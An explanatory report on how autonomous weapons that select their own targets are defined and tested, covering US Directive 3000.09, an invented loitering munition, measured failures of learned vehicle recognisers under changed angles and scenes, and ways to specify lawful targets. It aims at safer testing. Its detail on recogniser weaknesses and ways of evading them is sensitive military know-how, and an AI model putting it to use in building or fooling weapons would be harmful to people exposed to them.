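# Testing autonomous weapons that select their own targets

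## What these weapons do and how weapons are normally tested

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Navies have had a few for more than forty years, mostly guns that shoot down missiles close to a ship. Newer designs use cameras and recognition software over land, where tanks may be near tractors, buses and friendly troops. As with any munition, testers must show that such a weapon flies, hits and detonates as intended, but they must also show that it attacks the right targets.

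### Definitions

Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention". The International Committee of the Red Cross, the humanitarian body that promotes the laws of war, similarly described weapons that "select and apply force to targets without human intervention" in its 2021 position, quoted in *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems* (Conn, Assaad and Tessier, 2025). Its 2026 wording, reproduced in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026), differs little. The American definition is more explicit that a person has already activated the weapon.

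Both definitions depend on the word "select", and Sari points out that no authoritative account exists of what selecting a target involves. For testing, it is useful to define target selection narrowly, as the weapon's choice of which detected object to attack.

Under the American directive, a semi-autonomous weapon "is intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. It may still find and track possible targets, point them out to the operator, time the shot and steer itself to the target. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) gives the example of a fire-and-forget missile, which guides itself to a target that a person has picked. Some of these missiles lock on only after launch, and for them the directive relies on the crew's procedures to make it likely that the chosen target is the only thing in the seeker's view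 when it switches on.

Whether a weapon counts as autonomous depends largely on how specific a "specific target group" has to be. According to the Department of Defense, a particular formation of enemy tanks qualifies, but a model of tank or a general class of targets does not. A munition programmed to attack any armoured vehicle in a valley is therefore autonomous, even if the valley is small. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes a harder case, in which a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter to find cover before the drones arrive. The directive does not settle whether the drones may then seek out the tanks one by one.

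The directive also defines an autonomous weapon by its capability, as one that can select its targets, but a semi-autonomous weapon by its intended use, as one meant only for targets a person has chosen. The same aircraft with the same software can therefore belong in either category, depending on the mode in which a force plans to run it, and a tester cannot tell which by inspecting the hardware. For approval purposes, the directive treats a weapon with both modes as autonomous.

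Another common set of terms describes the human's role. The Congressional Research Service matches "human in the loop" to semi-autonomous weapons and "human out of the loop" to autonomous ones. "Human on the loop" describes a weapon that selects its own targets while an operator watches and can halt it. The directive calls this an operator-supervised autonomous weapon and classifies it as autonomous because the attack goes ahead unless the operator intervenes.

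Software that only recommends targets falls outside all of these categories. It produces lists, assessments or predictions, and a person decides what to do with them. Sari draws the line at whether the system itself applies force. That distinction is clear in law but a poor guide to danger, since recommending software may lead to many more civilian deaths even though humans remain in charge, as Conn and colleagues note. Some in Washington want to move the boundary. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank, favours treating the software that links sensors to shooters as itself a weapon system. A House committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

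Autonomy is also different from artificial intelligence. An anti-personnel mine attacks whoever steps on it but contains no AI, and the American directive explicitly excludes mines. Plenty of AI in military vehicles only handles uncontroversial tasks such as steering around obstacles.

The American definitions may soon change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. The deadline passed in early September, but no new text appears to have become public by early December 2026, so the January 2023 version is still the one to work from.

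### One engagement, step by step

An invented example makes the sequence easier to follow. The weapon is a loitering munition designed to attack armoured vehicles. It is a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target to dive into. Its commander sets a search area of 4 by 5 kilometres and a time limit of 30 minutes. Here, "recogniser" means the software that classifies objects from the weapon's sensor data.

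| Step | What the invented munition does | What people settled before launch |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Flies a pattern over the 20 square kilometres with its sensors running | The area, the launch time and the 30-minute limit |
| Detect | Registers 40 objects that stand out from the ground | How faint a signal counts as an object |
| Classify | The recogniser labels 5 of the 40 as armoured vehicles | The category "armoured vehicle" and the examples that define it in the software |
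| Select | Picks one of the 5 | The rule for preferring one candidate to another, but not the individual vehicle |
| Attack | Dives and detonates | Permission to use force on this category, in this area, in this half hour |
| Stop or continue | Breaks off if the label changes during the dive and resumes its search; ends the flight without an attack when time runs out | The conditions for breaking off |

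People have made decisions at every step, but nobody has decided that this particular vehicle on this road should be hit. Suppose that four of the five candidates are enemy tanks and the fifth is a tracked excavator that the recogniser has mislabelled. If the preference rule selects the excavator, the munition will dive into it accurately, and the engagement will be wrong even though every mechanical part worked.

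Sari also says that the operator usually sets a target profile in advance and the machine searches for things that match it. He adds that military targeting is a long process of narrowing down candidates, and that headquarters staff do most of it, with far more information and computing power than a munition can carry. He expects autonomous weapons to perform only the last few stages for the foreseeable future. On this account, even a fully autonomous weapon does only part of the selecting, because a person chose the category of target.

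There is a legal dispute about how much that earlier choice can cover. The law of armed conflict obliges those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. By Sari's account, the Red Cross suggests that the operator must fulfil this duty completely before launch. Sari argues that the duty applies to the actual object attacked, so nobody can fulfil it completely until the weapon has found that object. If he is right, the machine does part of the checking after launch, and the quality of its recogniser matters legally as well as militarily. The Red Cross holds that legal assessments may never be handed to a machine. On that view, the evidence from testing serves instead to help the operator judge before launch whether the category, area and time limit are tight enough to rely on.

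### Systems from narrow to wide

Phalanx, the US Navy's radar-guided gun, is the best-known autonomous weapon and among the narrowest, since it selects only among airborne threats such as missiles and aircraft. It entered service in 1980, and more than twenty other states have adopted it. Sari lists the steps it performs without operator input: search, detection, threat evaluation, tracking, engagement and an assessment of whether it has destroyed the target. This assessment is the "stop or continue" step, which matters more for a gun than for a munition that destroys itself. Such systems have mostly operated where civilians are absent, and very few harmless objects behave like a missile closing on a warship. Under US policy, which reflects this, operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed ships or bases against incoming materiel do not need the special senior review required for other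 autonomous weapons.

The Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition that dates from the early 1990s, searches for radar emitters to attack instead of waiting for targets to arrive. According to Just Security, it arguably met the Pentagon's technical definition of an autonomous weapon from the start. Its target category is narrow and comparatively easy to recognise because radars transmit signals. However, the Harpy searches a wider area than a ship's surroundings, and a radar signal doesn't show who is standing next to the antenna.

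Drones that recognise objects by camera widen the range of possible targets much further, but the public record on them is thin and contested. The Turkish Kargu-2 is the usual example. A 2021 United Nations report described its possible use as an autonomous weapon in Libya, against supply convoys and retreating fighters, without a data link between operator and munition. Some analysts concluded that it had been choosing its own targets. Its manufacturer, STM, disputes this and states that a human operator carries out precision strikes. Someone who sees only the wreckage has little means of telling which account is true, because the accounts differ over which software mode was used and what order was given.

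Russia deployed the V2U in February 2025, and Ukrainian intelligence later described it as an autonomous loitering munition. According to Just Security, it can reportedly perceive, select and attack targets without an operator, even where jamming has cut the radio link. That report comes from Ukraine, which is at war with Russia, and it describes what the munition can do but not what its users permit it to attack.

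Several American systems have much of the same capability but operate under tighter human control. Anduril's Altius drones can track targets and coordinate attacks as a group, and the company has marketed them as having an operator "on the loop". Yet its chief executive said in 2023 that a person makes the final decision on each engagement, which would make the Altius semi-autonomous in practice. Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600 could pursue a chosen target after losing their data link, but an operator piloted them for most of the flight. The drones that Ukraine sent against Russian airfields in June 2025 fall in between. Operators picked the final target groups on their screens, and onboard software could identify and prioritise targets within those groups after the signal dropped.

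It is uncertain whether the United States has fielded a fully autonomous offensive weapon. Just Security reads the directive to mean that the military does not currently authorise any, and knows of no report to the contrary, though the Pentagon has not said so directly. The Congressional Research Service stresses that American policy does not prohibit these weapons, and that senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the country is developing any. The two accounts are compatible because the policy requires systems to be approved individually, so a system can lack approval without being banned.

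### The ordinary test sequence

Weapons testing involves two checks. Verification checks that a product meets its written specification, and validation checks that it meets the need behind that specification. Suppose the specification for the invented munition requires the recogniser to label correctly at least 95 of every 100 tanks from 1,000 metres in daylight. If engineers count 96, the munition passes verification on that point. It may still fail validation if the brigade that asked for it expects to fight at dusk among farm buildings, even if it meets every requirement in its specification.

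Evidence for both checks comes from a series of tests that often overlap in time. Developmental testing looks for faults and measures performance under controlled conditions, while the design can still change. The manufacturer usually does much of the early work, and government engineers and test ranges take on more as the design settles. To test the invented munition, engineers might park a tank and three lorries at surveyed points, fly the munition past at fixed heights with an inert warhead, and log every label the recogniser produces. If the recogniser labels a lorry as a tank, they can repeat the pass with one thing changed to look for the cause.

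Operational testing assesses whether the weapon works for its mission when typical users operate it in realistic conditions. Soldiers from an ordinary unit plan the flight, set the area and launch the weapon, while an opposing force moves, hides and tries to disrupt the attack. Because many things change at once, the causes of problems are harder to identify, but the results are much more relevant to a commander. Each American service has an operational test agency separate from the programme office that buys the weapon, so that the people who need the weapon to succeed do not evaluate it themselves.

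In live-fire testing, testers set off real munitions against real or realistic targets to learn how badly a warhead damages a tank, or how well a vehicle and its crew survive a hit. If testers aimed the invented munition themselves and hit ten armoured hulls, they would learn a good deal about its warhead but nothing about how it selects targets.

Several Department of Defense offices share responsibility for testing autonomous weapons. The military services, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies verify, validate and test their own weapons. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering oversees developmental testing and how its standards are set, with particular attention to the risk that a weapon attacks an unintended target. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office is separate from the services, oversees the standards for realistic operational tests.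 The Director also approves the operational and live-fire test plans of the largest programmes and of others designated for the office's oversight. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer issues guidance on testing the AI inside the weapons.

A cheap munition bought in modest numbers could fall outside the Director's list. The directive would still require rigorous developmental and operational testing, but the service that wants the weapon would have more say over how realistic the tests are.

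The British Ministry of Defence's directive *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (JSP 936, November 2024) covers AI across all of defence, including weapons. The American directive instead covers weapons according to what they do, whatever technique they use. An old radar-hunting munition with no machine learning comes under the American rules because it selects its own targets, but the British AI rules may not cover it. A camera-guided munition that learned its targets from images would come under both. It is also harder to test, because what it selects depends heavily on its surroundings.

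## Why flight is predictable and target choice depends on context

Testers can use equations of motion and results from tested conditions to predict where a bomb will land in untested ones. No such equations exist for software that has learned to recognise vehicles from example images. Software that labels tanks correctly on a desert range may or may not do so at the edge of a village, and testers usually have to try it there to find out.

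### How a few drops predict the rest

If air resistance is ignored, an unguided bomb released in level flight lands v√(2h/g) ahead of the release point, where v is the aircraft's speed, h its height and g the acceleration due to gravity. At 200 metres per second, a bomb released from 2,000 metres travels forward 4,039 metres, and one released from 3,000 metres travels 4,946 metres. Nobody needs to test a drop from 2,500 metres, because the formula gives 4,515 metres. Even without the formula, averaging the two test results would give an estimate only 23 metres short.

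Air resistance shortens these distances and adds one main unknown, the drag coefficient. Engineers weigh and measure the bomb, record the air density, and work out the coefficient from a few tracked drops. They can then calculate the path for other heights, speeds and winds.

Individual bombs still scatter around the predicted point. Testers summarise the scatter as the circular error probable (CEP), the radius around the aim point within which half the rounds land. If the misses follow a bell curve of the same width in every direction, the share landing within a distance r is 1 − (1/2)^((r/CEP)²). Suppose the invented loitering munition, carrying an inert warhead, dives at a painted mark 25 times and the results give a CEP of 2 metres. About 94% of dives should end within 4 metres of the mark and 99.8% within 6. Even this small sample places the true CEP between about 1.7 and 2.5 metres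 with 95% confidence.

In *Acquisition Challenges of Autonomous Systems* (2018), Tate and Sparrow, analysts at the Institute for Defense Analyses, explain when testers can infer how a system will perform in conditions they haven't tested. Their example is a car tyre, which has to cope with far more combinations of surface, temperature, water and bends than anyone could try. Testers choose a few combinations and use statistics to estimate performance in the rest, a method called design of experiments. It works if testers know which conditions matter, there are not too many of them, performance changes smoothly between the tested points, and testers know in advance where it might change abruptly. Tate and Sparrow expect that autonomous systems will generally fail to meet at least one of these requirements.

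Much of the problem of choosing targets used to fall outside weapons testing. A rifle's safety certification covers whether it might explode in the user's face and whether its bullets go only where the user aims. Armies rely on screening and training to stop soldiers from aiming at friendly troops. If a weapon chooses its own targets, its designers and testers have to take on that job too.

### Where context enters the weapon

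US Air Force Colonel John Boyd described decision-making as a repeated loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) uses this loop to set out what testers should examine. In an autonomous weapon, sensors observe by turning physical signals into data, and motors or warheads act by turning commands into physical effects, while orienting and deciding happen entirely in software.

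The invented munition observes when its camera forms an image, orients when the recogniser labels the objects in it, decides when it picks one of them, and acts when it dives. Context affects every stage. Haze degrades the image and wind pushes the munition during the dive, but engineers can calculate most of these effects using optics and aerodynamics. Prediction becomes difficult at the orient stage, where the guidebook places automatic target recognition. Problems can also grow as they move through the loop. A slight blur that would barely disturb the dive could change a label, and with it the choice of target.

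A learned recogniser contains millions of numerical weights. Training adjusts them until the recogniser's labels match the correct ones on a large set of example images. Engineers can read every weight and compute the exact output for any image they already have. But they have no formula for predicting whether the output will be right from outside conditions, such as the viewing angle or the type of field.

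The guidebook calls such software a black box because no designer explicitly chose the patterns it relies on, which depend on the training data as well as the code. Its example is a self-driving vehicle that might stop whenever its camera detects a certain shade of red, whatever the object's shape. Such a system could pass many tests with real stop signs.

A successful test therefore gives little assurance about how the weapon will choose targets in similar conditions. Testing a bomb's fall from one height is a good guide to how it will fall from 50 metres higher. But two pictures of a tank taken from points 50 metres apart may differ in a detail that the recogniser depends on, and nobody knows what that detail is. According to the Department of Defense, these components may have "no underlying physics model" that consistently predicts their outputs, so testers need comprehensive trials of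 the whole system, even though there can be billions or trillions of possible combinations of conditions.

### Two early failures

In 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson described an experimental US Air Force target recogniser that became much less accurate when its sensor data changed, according to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, an article that Air & Space Forces Magazine (2021) relayed that December. The recogniser performed well on data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. It then received data from a different sensor, looking for several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson put its accuracy on this data at about 25%, although the software's stated confidence in its answers was about 90%.

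The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so the result cannot show which change caused the poor performance. Simpson also gave no sample size. Military Times later described the 25% as a result "in real conditions", although the original report concerned a test. The gap between the program's accuracy and its confidence is probably the more useful finding. Suppose the invented munition attacks only when its recogniser's confidence is at least 85%. If that confidence behaved like the Air Force program's, most of the recogniser's errors would still pass the threshold. Simpson blamed the training data and did not think the Air Force should give up on such software.

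In the other case, people were trying to avoid detection. Eight Marines spent six days helping to train a system that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had built to identify humans, according to Futurism. *Marines Outwitted an AI Security Camera by Hiding in a Cardboard Box* (Hauptman, 2023), drawing on Paul Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds*, recounts that the Marines then took just a day to find ways of approaching it undetected. This is an anecdote about one small team and an experimental system, with no published count of attempts. But it illustrates that a recogniser's output depends on how people behave in front of it, whereas the behaviour of people on the ground cannot alter the path of an unguided bomb.

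### Measurements under changed conditions

More recent experiments are much more informative because they change one condition at a time. For the radar benchmark in *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), a drone imaged 40 types of civilian vehicle from several angles in five kinds of scene. Random guessing would be right 2.5% of the time. The table gives results for ConvNeXt, a modern image-recognition network.

| Difference between training and test images | Correct labels |
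|---|---|
| None (images split at random) | 96.0% |
| Radar frequency, from 9.6 to 14.6 gigahertz | 88.4% |
| Polarisation of the radar signal | 83.1% |
| Angle below the horizontal, from 15° to 30° | 63.2% |
| The same, from 15° to 45° | 45.1% |
| The same, from 15° to 60° | 21.3% |
| Side of the vehicle in view (training covered one sixth of the circle) | 21.1% |
| Scene, from open ground to city, factory and woodland | 16.5% |

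Raising the radar frequency by half lowered accuracy by less than 8 percentage points, but the first step to a steeper radar angle lowered it by 33. Smaller training sets explain some of the losses, but not their ranking. The polarisation and angle tests used training sets of the same size, yet ConvNeXt averaged 83% on the polarisation test and 43% on the angle test. A radar engineer might have guessed part of this order, but the size of each drop had to be measured.

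Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, examined the angle problem more closely on the same images. (SAR, or synthetic aperture radar, builds a picture from echoes collected along a flight path.) He trained networks on 14 different sets of angles, always with 230 images per vehicle type, so sets with more angles did not have more images. Average accuracy was 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees from the test angle, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees.

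In one of his cases, a network trained on images at 15 and 60 degrees labelled 73% of new images correctly at those two angles, but only 58% at 30 degrees and 57% at 45. Interpolating between the training angles, as a ballistics engineer would for a bomb, might have suggested about 73% at both. Distance from the training angles was also only a rough guide to accuracy, because individual results at a 15-degree gap ranged from 37% to 73%.

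A loitering munition could encounter differences like these in a single flight. If the invented munition circles at 500 metres, it views a vehicle at 27 degrees below the horizontal when the vehicle is 1,000 metres away across the ground, and at 59 degrees when it is 300 metres away.

Very small changes in viewing angle can be harmless. On MSTAR, an older set of radar images of ten military vehicles, networks normally train on images taken at 17 degrees and are tested on images taken at 15, and they score about 99%. However, Shaya found that a network could get much of this score from the background alone. He blanked out the middle of every image, leaving a thin frame of ground around the edge, and a network trained on these frames still named the right vehicle 73.3% of the time, against 10% for guessing. Earlier researchers had also noticed that the ground around each vehicle looked similar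 in the training and test images, so networks could use it to identify the vehicle.

That shortcut fails when the ground changes. On the newer images, a network trained on open ground scored 96.8% on held-out images from the same scenes and 22.8% in cities, factories and woodland. Showing it only the vehicle and its immediate surroundings raised the score in those unfamiliar settings to 30.8%. The wider background therefore accounted for only 8 points of the 74-point fall. Some of the rest probably occurred because nearby buildings and trees can partly hide the vehicles' radar signatures or add their own echoes to them.

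A network pretrained on about 180,000 radar images matched ConvNeXt's score of 99.1% on MSTAR but relied more on the background, which the score does not measure.

Another of Shaya's experiments tested the network on vehicle types that had no training images within 45 degrees of the test angle. When every type had this gap, accuracy was 22.4%. When only a few types had it and the rest had images at the test angle, accuracy on those few fell to 9.0%, mostly because the network mistook them for vehicles it had seen from that angle. Filling in most of a reference library can thus increase the risk that a weapon misidentifies the remaining vehicles and attacks the wrong target.

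These figures probably overstate the problem for the invented munition, because separating tanks from everything else should be easier than telling one model of van from another. But accuracy falls on simpler tasks too. In *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains*, Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026) trained an infrared detector that only had to find vehicles of any kind in drone images. They measured its mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and penalises missed vehicles, false alarms and badly placed outlines. The detector scored 63.3 on test images from its training datasets, 50.8 on a new dataset filmed from a similar viewpoint, and 25.6 on one filmed from only 5 to 20 metres up.

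Part of that last drop might be because the low-altitude images are harder. Eker and colleagues can separate this from the effect of unfamiliarity because they also trained a detector with real infrared images from each new dataset. It scored 67.5 on the similar dataset and 52.3 on the very different one. Unfamiliarity therefore lowered the scores by about 17 and 27 points respectively, while about 11 points of the second drop remained even after training. Infrared adds difficulties of its own because a vehicle's heat signature changes with the weather, the time of day and the sensor's calibration (*YOLOatr*, 2025).

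Other research on aerial images supports this. *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (2025), a survey of the field, reports that a standard detector performs half as well on drone images as on ground-level photographs. *The Gap Is in the Geometry* (2026), a review of a decade of studies, concludes that accuracy depends largely on altitude, view and object size, and that larger models help little.

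There is also evidence that designers can reduce the sensitivity. *IRASNet* (2024) describes a radar recogniser built to suppress background clutter. The recogniser labelled 93.4% of images correctly against types of clutter absent from its training, compared with 85% to 88% for three rival methods. *Quantum-Inspired Robust and Scalable SAR Object Classification* (2026) describes a different kind of model, which mostly ignored the background in MSTAR images. But the model began to rely on the backgrounds when the researchers altered them to match the type of vehicle, so its resistance to background effects depended on the data as well as the design.

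In *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models*, Panev, Jeon and colleagues (2026) looked for settings where detectors perform poorly before collecting more data. The team, from Carnegie Mellon University and the US Army's research laboratory among others, generated 5,453 artificial aerial images across nine kinds of scene. They tested three vehicle detectors, each trained on three real datasets. The detectors scored below their own average on urban scenes in all nine combinations and on industrial scenes in seven. Adding a few thousand real images of the weak settings improved eight of the nine, by up to 13 points. Adding the same number of randomly chosen images made two of the three detectors worse in most scenes. Testers can therefore find some weaknesses before collecting more real images, and developers can fix them, but only in settings that someone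 thought to include in the search. The team measured these gains on artificial images, which may overstate them.

All of these experiments used public images and openly described networks. Armed forces may have better recognisers and much better data. But they have fewer pictures of enemy equipment than car makers have of pedestrians, as Defense One points out, and the pictures they have often come from a narrow range of viewpoints.

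### Objections to the distinction

Physical systems can also surprise their testers. Motors fail in the cold, and control surfaces flutter. Drag rises steeply as a bomb approaches the speed of sound, so low-speed drops would poorly predict a fast one. But engineers can use aerodynamics to predict roughly where this rise occurs and run more tests there. A recogniser's output can also change sharply when its input changes slightly, but engineers have no theory that predicts where this will happen.

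Errors of flight can kill as well as errors of recognition. Moffett (2026), in *Faster, not wiser*, writes that the Russian drones that struck the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 were operating beyond their operators' control and had been trained to attack fuel canisters. He writes that one miscalculated its flight path and exploded near three civilians, killing them all. If so, even perfect target recognition would not have saved them. His brief account doesn't establish why the flight path was wrong, and a drone that steers by software can make navigation errors that are more like recognition errors than ballistic scatter. Moffett also argues that treating every fuel canister as a target probably amounts to a war crime, however accurately the drones fly.

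Target choice also depends on context in weapons without machine learning, so the distinction is not really between old software and AI. Mines are one example. Another is the Patriot air-defence batteries that classified aircraft by written rules and shot down friendly ones in Iraq in 2003. With a simple rule, though, testers can read the conditions for an attack and work out what else might meet them. If a weapon attacks any hot metal object between 6 and 8 metres long, they can list the lorries that qualify without a flight test. This gets harder as the rules multiply. The Department of Defense warns that large, complex programs can be nearly impossible to analyse comprehensively even if they contain no machine learning.

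People also make terrible mistakes. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, lists a 2015 American strike on an Afghan medical facility that killed at least 42 people, and a 2021 American strike on misidentified people that killed ten civilians, seven of them children. It also lists what appears to have been an American strike on an Iranian elementary school in March 2026 that killed at least 175 people, though this is a less clear example of human error because there is speculation that AI played some part.

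These cases are a good reason not to demand perfection from a machine, but they do not make its performance any easier to predict. To compare people and recognisers fairly, testers would need error rates for both in the same settings, and armies rarely measure the human rates. As Tate and Sparrow observe, nobody tries to prove that an infantryman will never shoot a civilian. Human errors also vary from one soldier to the next, while every munition running the same recogniser may make the same mistake in the same scene.

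### Clutter and ground combat

The problem is much smaller over the open sea or high in the air, where there are few objects, backgrounds are plain, and civilian traffic often follows known routes. A recogniser there has less to mistake for its target, and testers have fewer conditions to cover. More civilian objects would also mean more chances of error, even if the recogniser performed no worse.

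In *We Shot the Wrong People*, an October article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Ray Ramos (2026) argues that autonomous weapons cannot replace human judgement in close combat on the ground. Ramos, who led a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan, accepts that they may work at high altitude, on the open ocean and in structured airspace. But a child crouching by a road might be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and soldiers have to infer which from behaviour and social cues. Ramos thinks that AI calculates probabilities from patterns and does not judge, so more data and computing power will not close the gap. By his account, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and other defence figures regard such gaps as temporary.

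Ramos's experience supports part of the case for machines. In 2009 radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was approaching. He authorised them to fire, and two Rangers were wounded. He acknowledges that software combining the sensor feeds and flagging contradictions might have changed the outcome. He wants such software to inform the decision without making it.

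One objection is that clutter is a matter of degree. A tank column on an empty plain is a ground target, yet it may be easier to recognise than a warship among ferries and fishing boats. Clutter varies across desert, farmland, villages and city centres, and the measured weaknesses also vary by degree. Panev and colleagues show that developers can reduce some of these weaknesses with the right images. On this view, a force could approve the hypothetical munition for open country but not for towns, and widen the permission as evidence accumulated.

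This reply is fairly convincing for armoured vehicles, which look distinctive and are usually military wherever they appear. It is much weaker for people. Even a clear photograph of a child by the road does not show what the child intends, so better recognition would not settle whether an attack was right. Even for vehicles, the amount of clutter can change during a mission. The enemy may drive its tanks into a village because the munition performs well in the open, or a column of refugees may come down the road within half an hour of launch.

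Every Ukrainian drone company that spoke to Military Times claimed to leave the final strike decision to a human operator. One of them, Aero Center, said it does this to avoid hitting civilians.

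## Stating what counts as a correct target and where the weapon may be used

Suppose the army buying the invented munition requires only that it "discriminates reliably" between military and civilian vehicles. Testers fly it 100 times, with a working enemy tank in clear view on 75 of the flights. The munition attacks on 60 of those 75 flights and on none of the other 25. In the 60 attacks, it dives at 57 working tanks, one burnt-out tank, one inflatable decoy and one tractor.

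The manufacturer counts one error in 60 attacks (1.7%), the attack on the tractor, because the wreck and the decoy both looked like tanks and had nobody inside. A government tester counts all three as errors (5%). The brigade that wants the weapon cares more that it failed to attack a tank on 18 of 75 opportunities. They all have the same data, and "reliably" is too vague to determine who is right. Testers can mark a result right or wrong only if somebody has written down beforehand what the munition should do.

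Correct targets and permitted areas of use are hard to specify. The Department of Defense's guidebook describes engineers trying to specify a robot arm that picks up a tool without touching anything else. If they write that the arm shall grasp the tool and shall not contact objects, the requirements contradict each other, because the tool is also an object. If they forbid contact only with the objects on a list, the arm may hit anything missing from the list. If they delete the requirement as untestable, the designer has to guess what they wanted.

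The guidebook recommends specifying both the actions the system can take and the circumstances in which each is correct. Commanders can leave a lot unsaid when they give orders to people. For example, a gunner doesn't need to be told to ignore a tank on display outside a museum, but the munition's designers and testers need to be told that the munition should ignore it.

### What the American directive requires

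The 2023 text of Directive 3000.09 sets out three things that testing, together with training and doctrine, must give "sufficient confidence" about:

- The weapon functions as anticipated in realistic environments, against adversaries who adapt and take practicable countermeasures.
- It completes its attacks within a time, an area and other limits that match what the commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it ends the engagement or obtains further input from the operator.
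- It is robust enough to minimise both the probability and the consequences of failures.

The Department of Defense defines failure broadly, and the causes it lists include human error, jamming, decoys and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield". The manufacturer therefore could not excuse the attack on the decoy by blaming the enemy. But minimising failure means reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still accomplishing the mission, so a weapon that never attacks anything would not satisfy the directive.

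An unintended engagement is the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. The term also covers unacceptable collateral damage. Because the definition depends mainly on intention, an attack might be lawful and still be unintended, for example if the munition strayed outside its area and destroyed a real enemy tank.

The directive gives no figure for "acceptable", but it ties the standard of testing to the potential consequences of an unintended engagement, which is a reason to set stricter limits for worse errors. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering oversees work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, and on concrete, testable requirements for the parts of a weapon that do not use AI. For the AI, the Under Secretary and the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer have to turn the department's ethical principles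 into testable requirements. One of those principles is that AI should have "explicit, well-defined uses". These rules probably leave each programme to propose its own error limits for a recogniser.

The update the White House ordered in June could change these demands. Just Security recommends tighter definitions in the update, because people use the same terms for different things and the confusion can cause dangerous oversights in deployment. A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, warning that a rapid revision could put American and allied troops at risk. He asked how the department would offset the danger if the new text shortened testing or limited human judgement. The White House memorandum calls for both faster adoption and rigorous testing but does not specify which takes priority if they conflict.

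### Describing the target

A target description has to use features that the weapon's sensor can detect and a tester can check. "Armoured vehicle" is too loose, because some ambulances and the vans that carry cash to banks are also armoured. The invented specification permits attacks only on tracked vehicles with a turret and a visible gun. This excludes wheeled armoured cars, many of which would be lawful targets. The army accepts this because very few civilian vehicles could fit the description.

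The description does not identify the vehicle's owner. Russia and Ukraine both use T-72 tanks, so a recogniser could label one correctly and the munition could still attack its own side. The specification therefore forbids launches into any area that contains friendly armour.

The target description must also be independent of the recognition software. If "armoured vehicle" meant whatever the software labelled as one, the software could never be wrong. Testers know what each object on the range is because they put it there, and they check the targets the munition selects against that knowledge.

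The next item is a list of protected and ambiguous objects. Ambulances, buses, fire engines, tractors and excavators are easy to classify. Other objects, such as a wreck, a decoy, a tank on a road transporter or a turretless recovery vehicle, need a decision before the trial. The invented specification counts wrecks and decoys as wrong targets because attacking them wastes munitions and may still kill someone nearby. It permits attacking the tank on the transporter. The camera may not be able to distinguish a museum's tank from a working one, so planners have to exclude the museum from the search area.

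As with the robot arm, no list of forbidden objects can be complete, so the munition may attack only objects that show all the required features. The list mainly helps testers make sure that their trials include the difficult objects.

### Surrender, civilian use and proportionality

Whether a target is lawful depends partly on facts that an image does not show. Sari divides the legal duty to verify a target into four parts: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding the legal character of the object, and establishing which individual person or object the attack is aimed at. Testers can measure much of this by parking known vehicles in front of the munition, except for legal character, which may depend on what people are doing or intend to do. Testers can exclude such judgments from the weapon's task, leave them to a human, or restrict where and when a force may use the weapon.

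Civilian use is the easiest of these to exclude. A lorry may be carrying shells or bread, and an overhead camera often cannot show which. The hypothetical munition therefore never attacks lorries, so testers only have to check that it follows this rule, not whether it can tell a lorry in military use from one in civilian use. Older autonomous weapons mostly avoided the problem in the same way, by attacking targets such as missiles and military aircraft, which are military objectives by nature.

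Surrender is more difficult, because soldiers must not attack a tank crew that has surrendered, even though the tank looks the same. Engineers could train the recogniser to detect a white flag, and testers could count how often it succeeded. But a munition that scored well on this test might still miss a crew that had no flag and climbed out with their hands up. The invented specification restricts use to areas that ground fighting has not yet reached, where crews have few opponents to surrender to, so the problem is rarer but can still occur.

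Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. The specification leaves this judgement to the commander, but Sari points out that assessing proportionality requires a verified target. A commander who has not finished verifying the target at launch therefore cannot have finished assessing proportionality either.

One partial answer is to plan for the worst case. The commander excludes any part of the 20 square kilometres where an attack on a permitted target might be disproportionate at some point in the half hour. This would not satisfy someone who fully accepts Sari's argument, and civilians may still arrive after launch. Lawyers consider such arrangements in a separate weapons review. Testers can at least check that the munition keeps to the boundaries and that the commander has the information needed to draw them.

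### The operating envelope and doubtful cases

The White House memorandum defines reliability as the ability to perform as required, without failure, "under given conditions", so a reliability figure means little until someone states those conditions. It defines robustness as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, including outside the intended conditions. Testers need trials within the intended conditions to measure errors against the limits, and trials outside them mostly to check that the munition does not attack.

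The invented munition's envelope is limited to daylight, visibility of at least 5 kilometres, and open farmland without snow or inhabited buildings. Within it, the munition may classify a vehicle only from a height of 500 metres and a horizontal distance of 300 to 1,000 metres, which limits the viewing angle.

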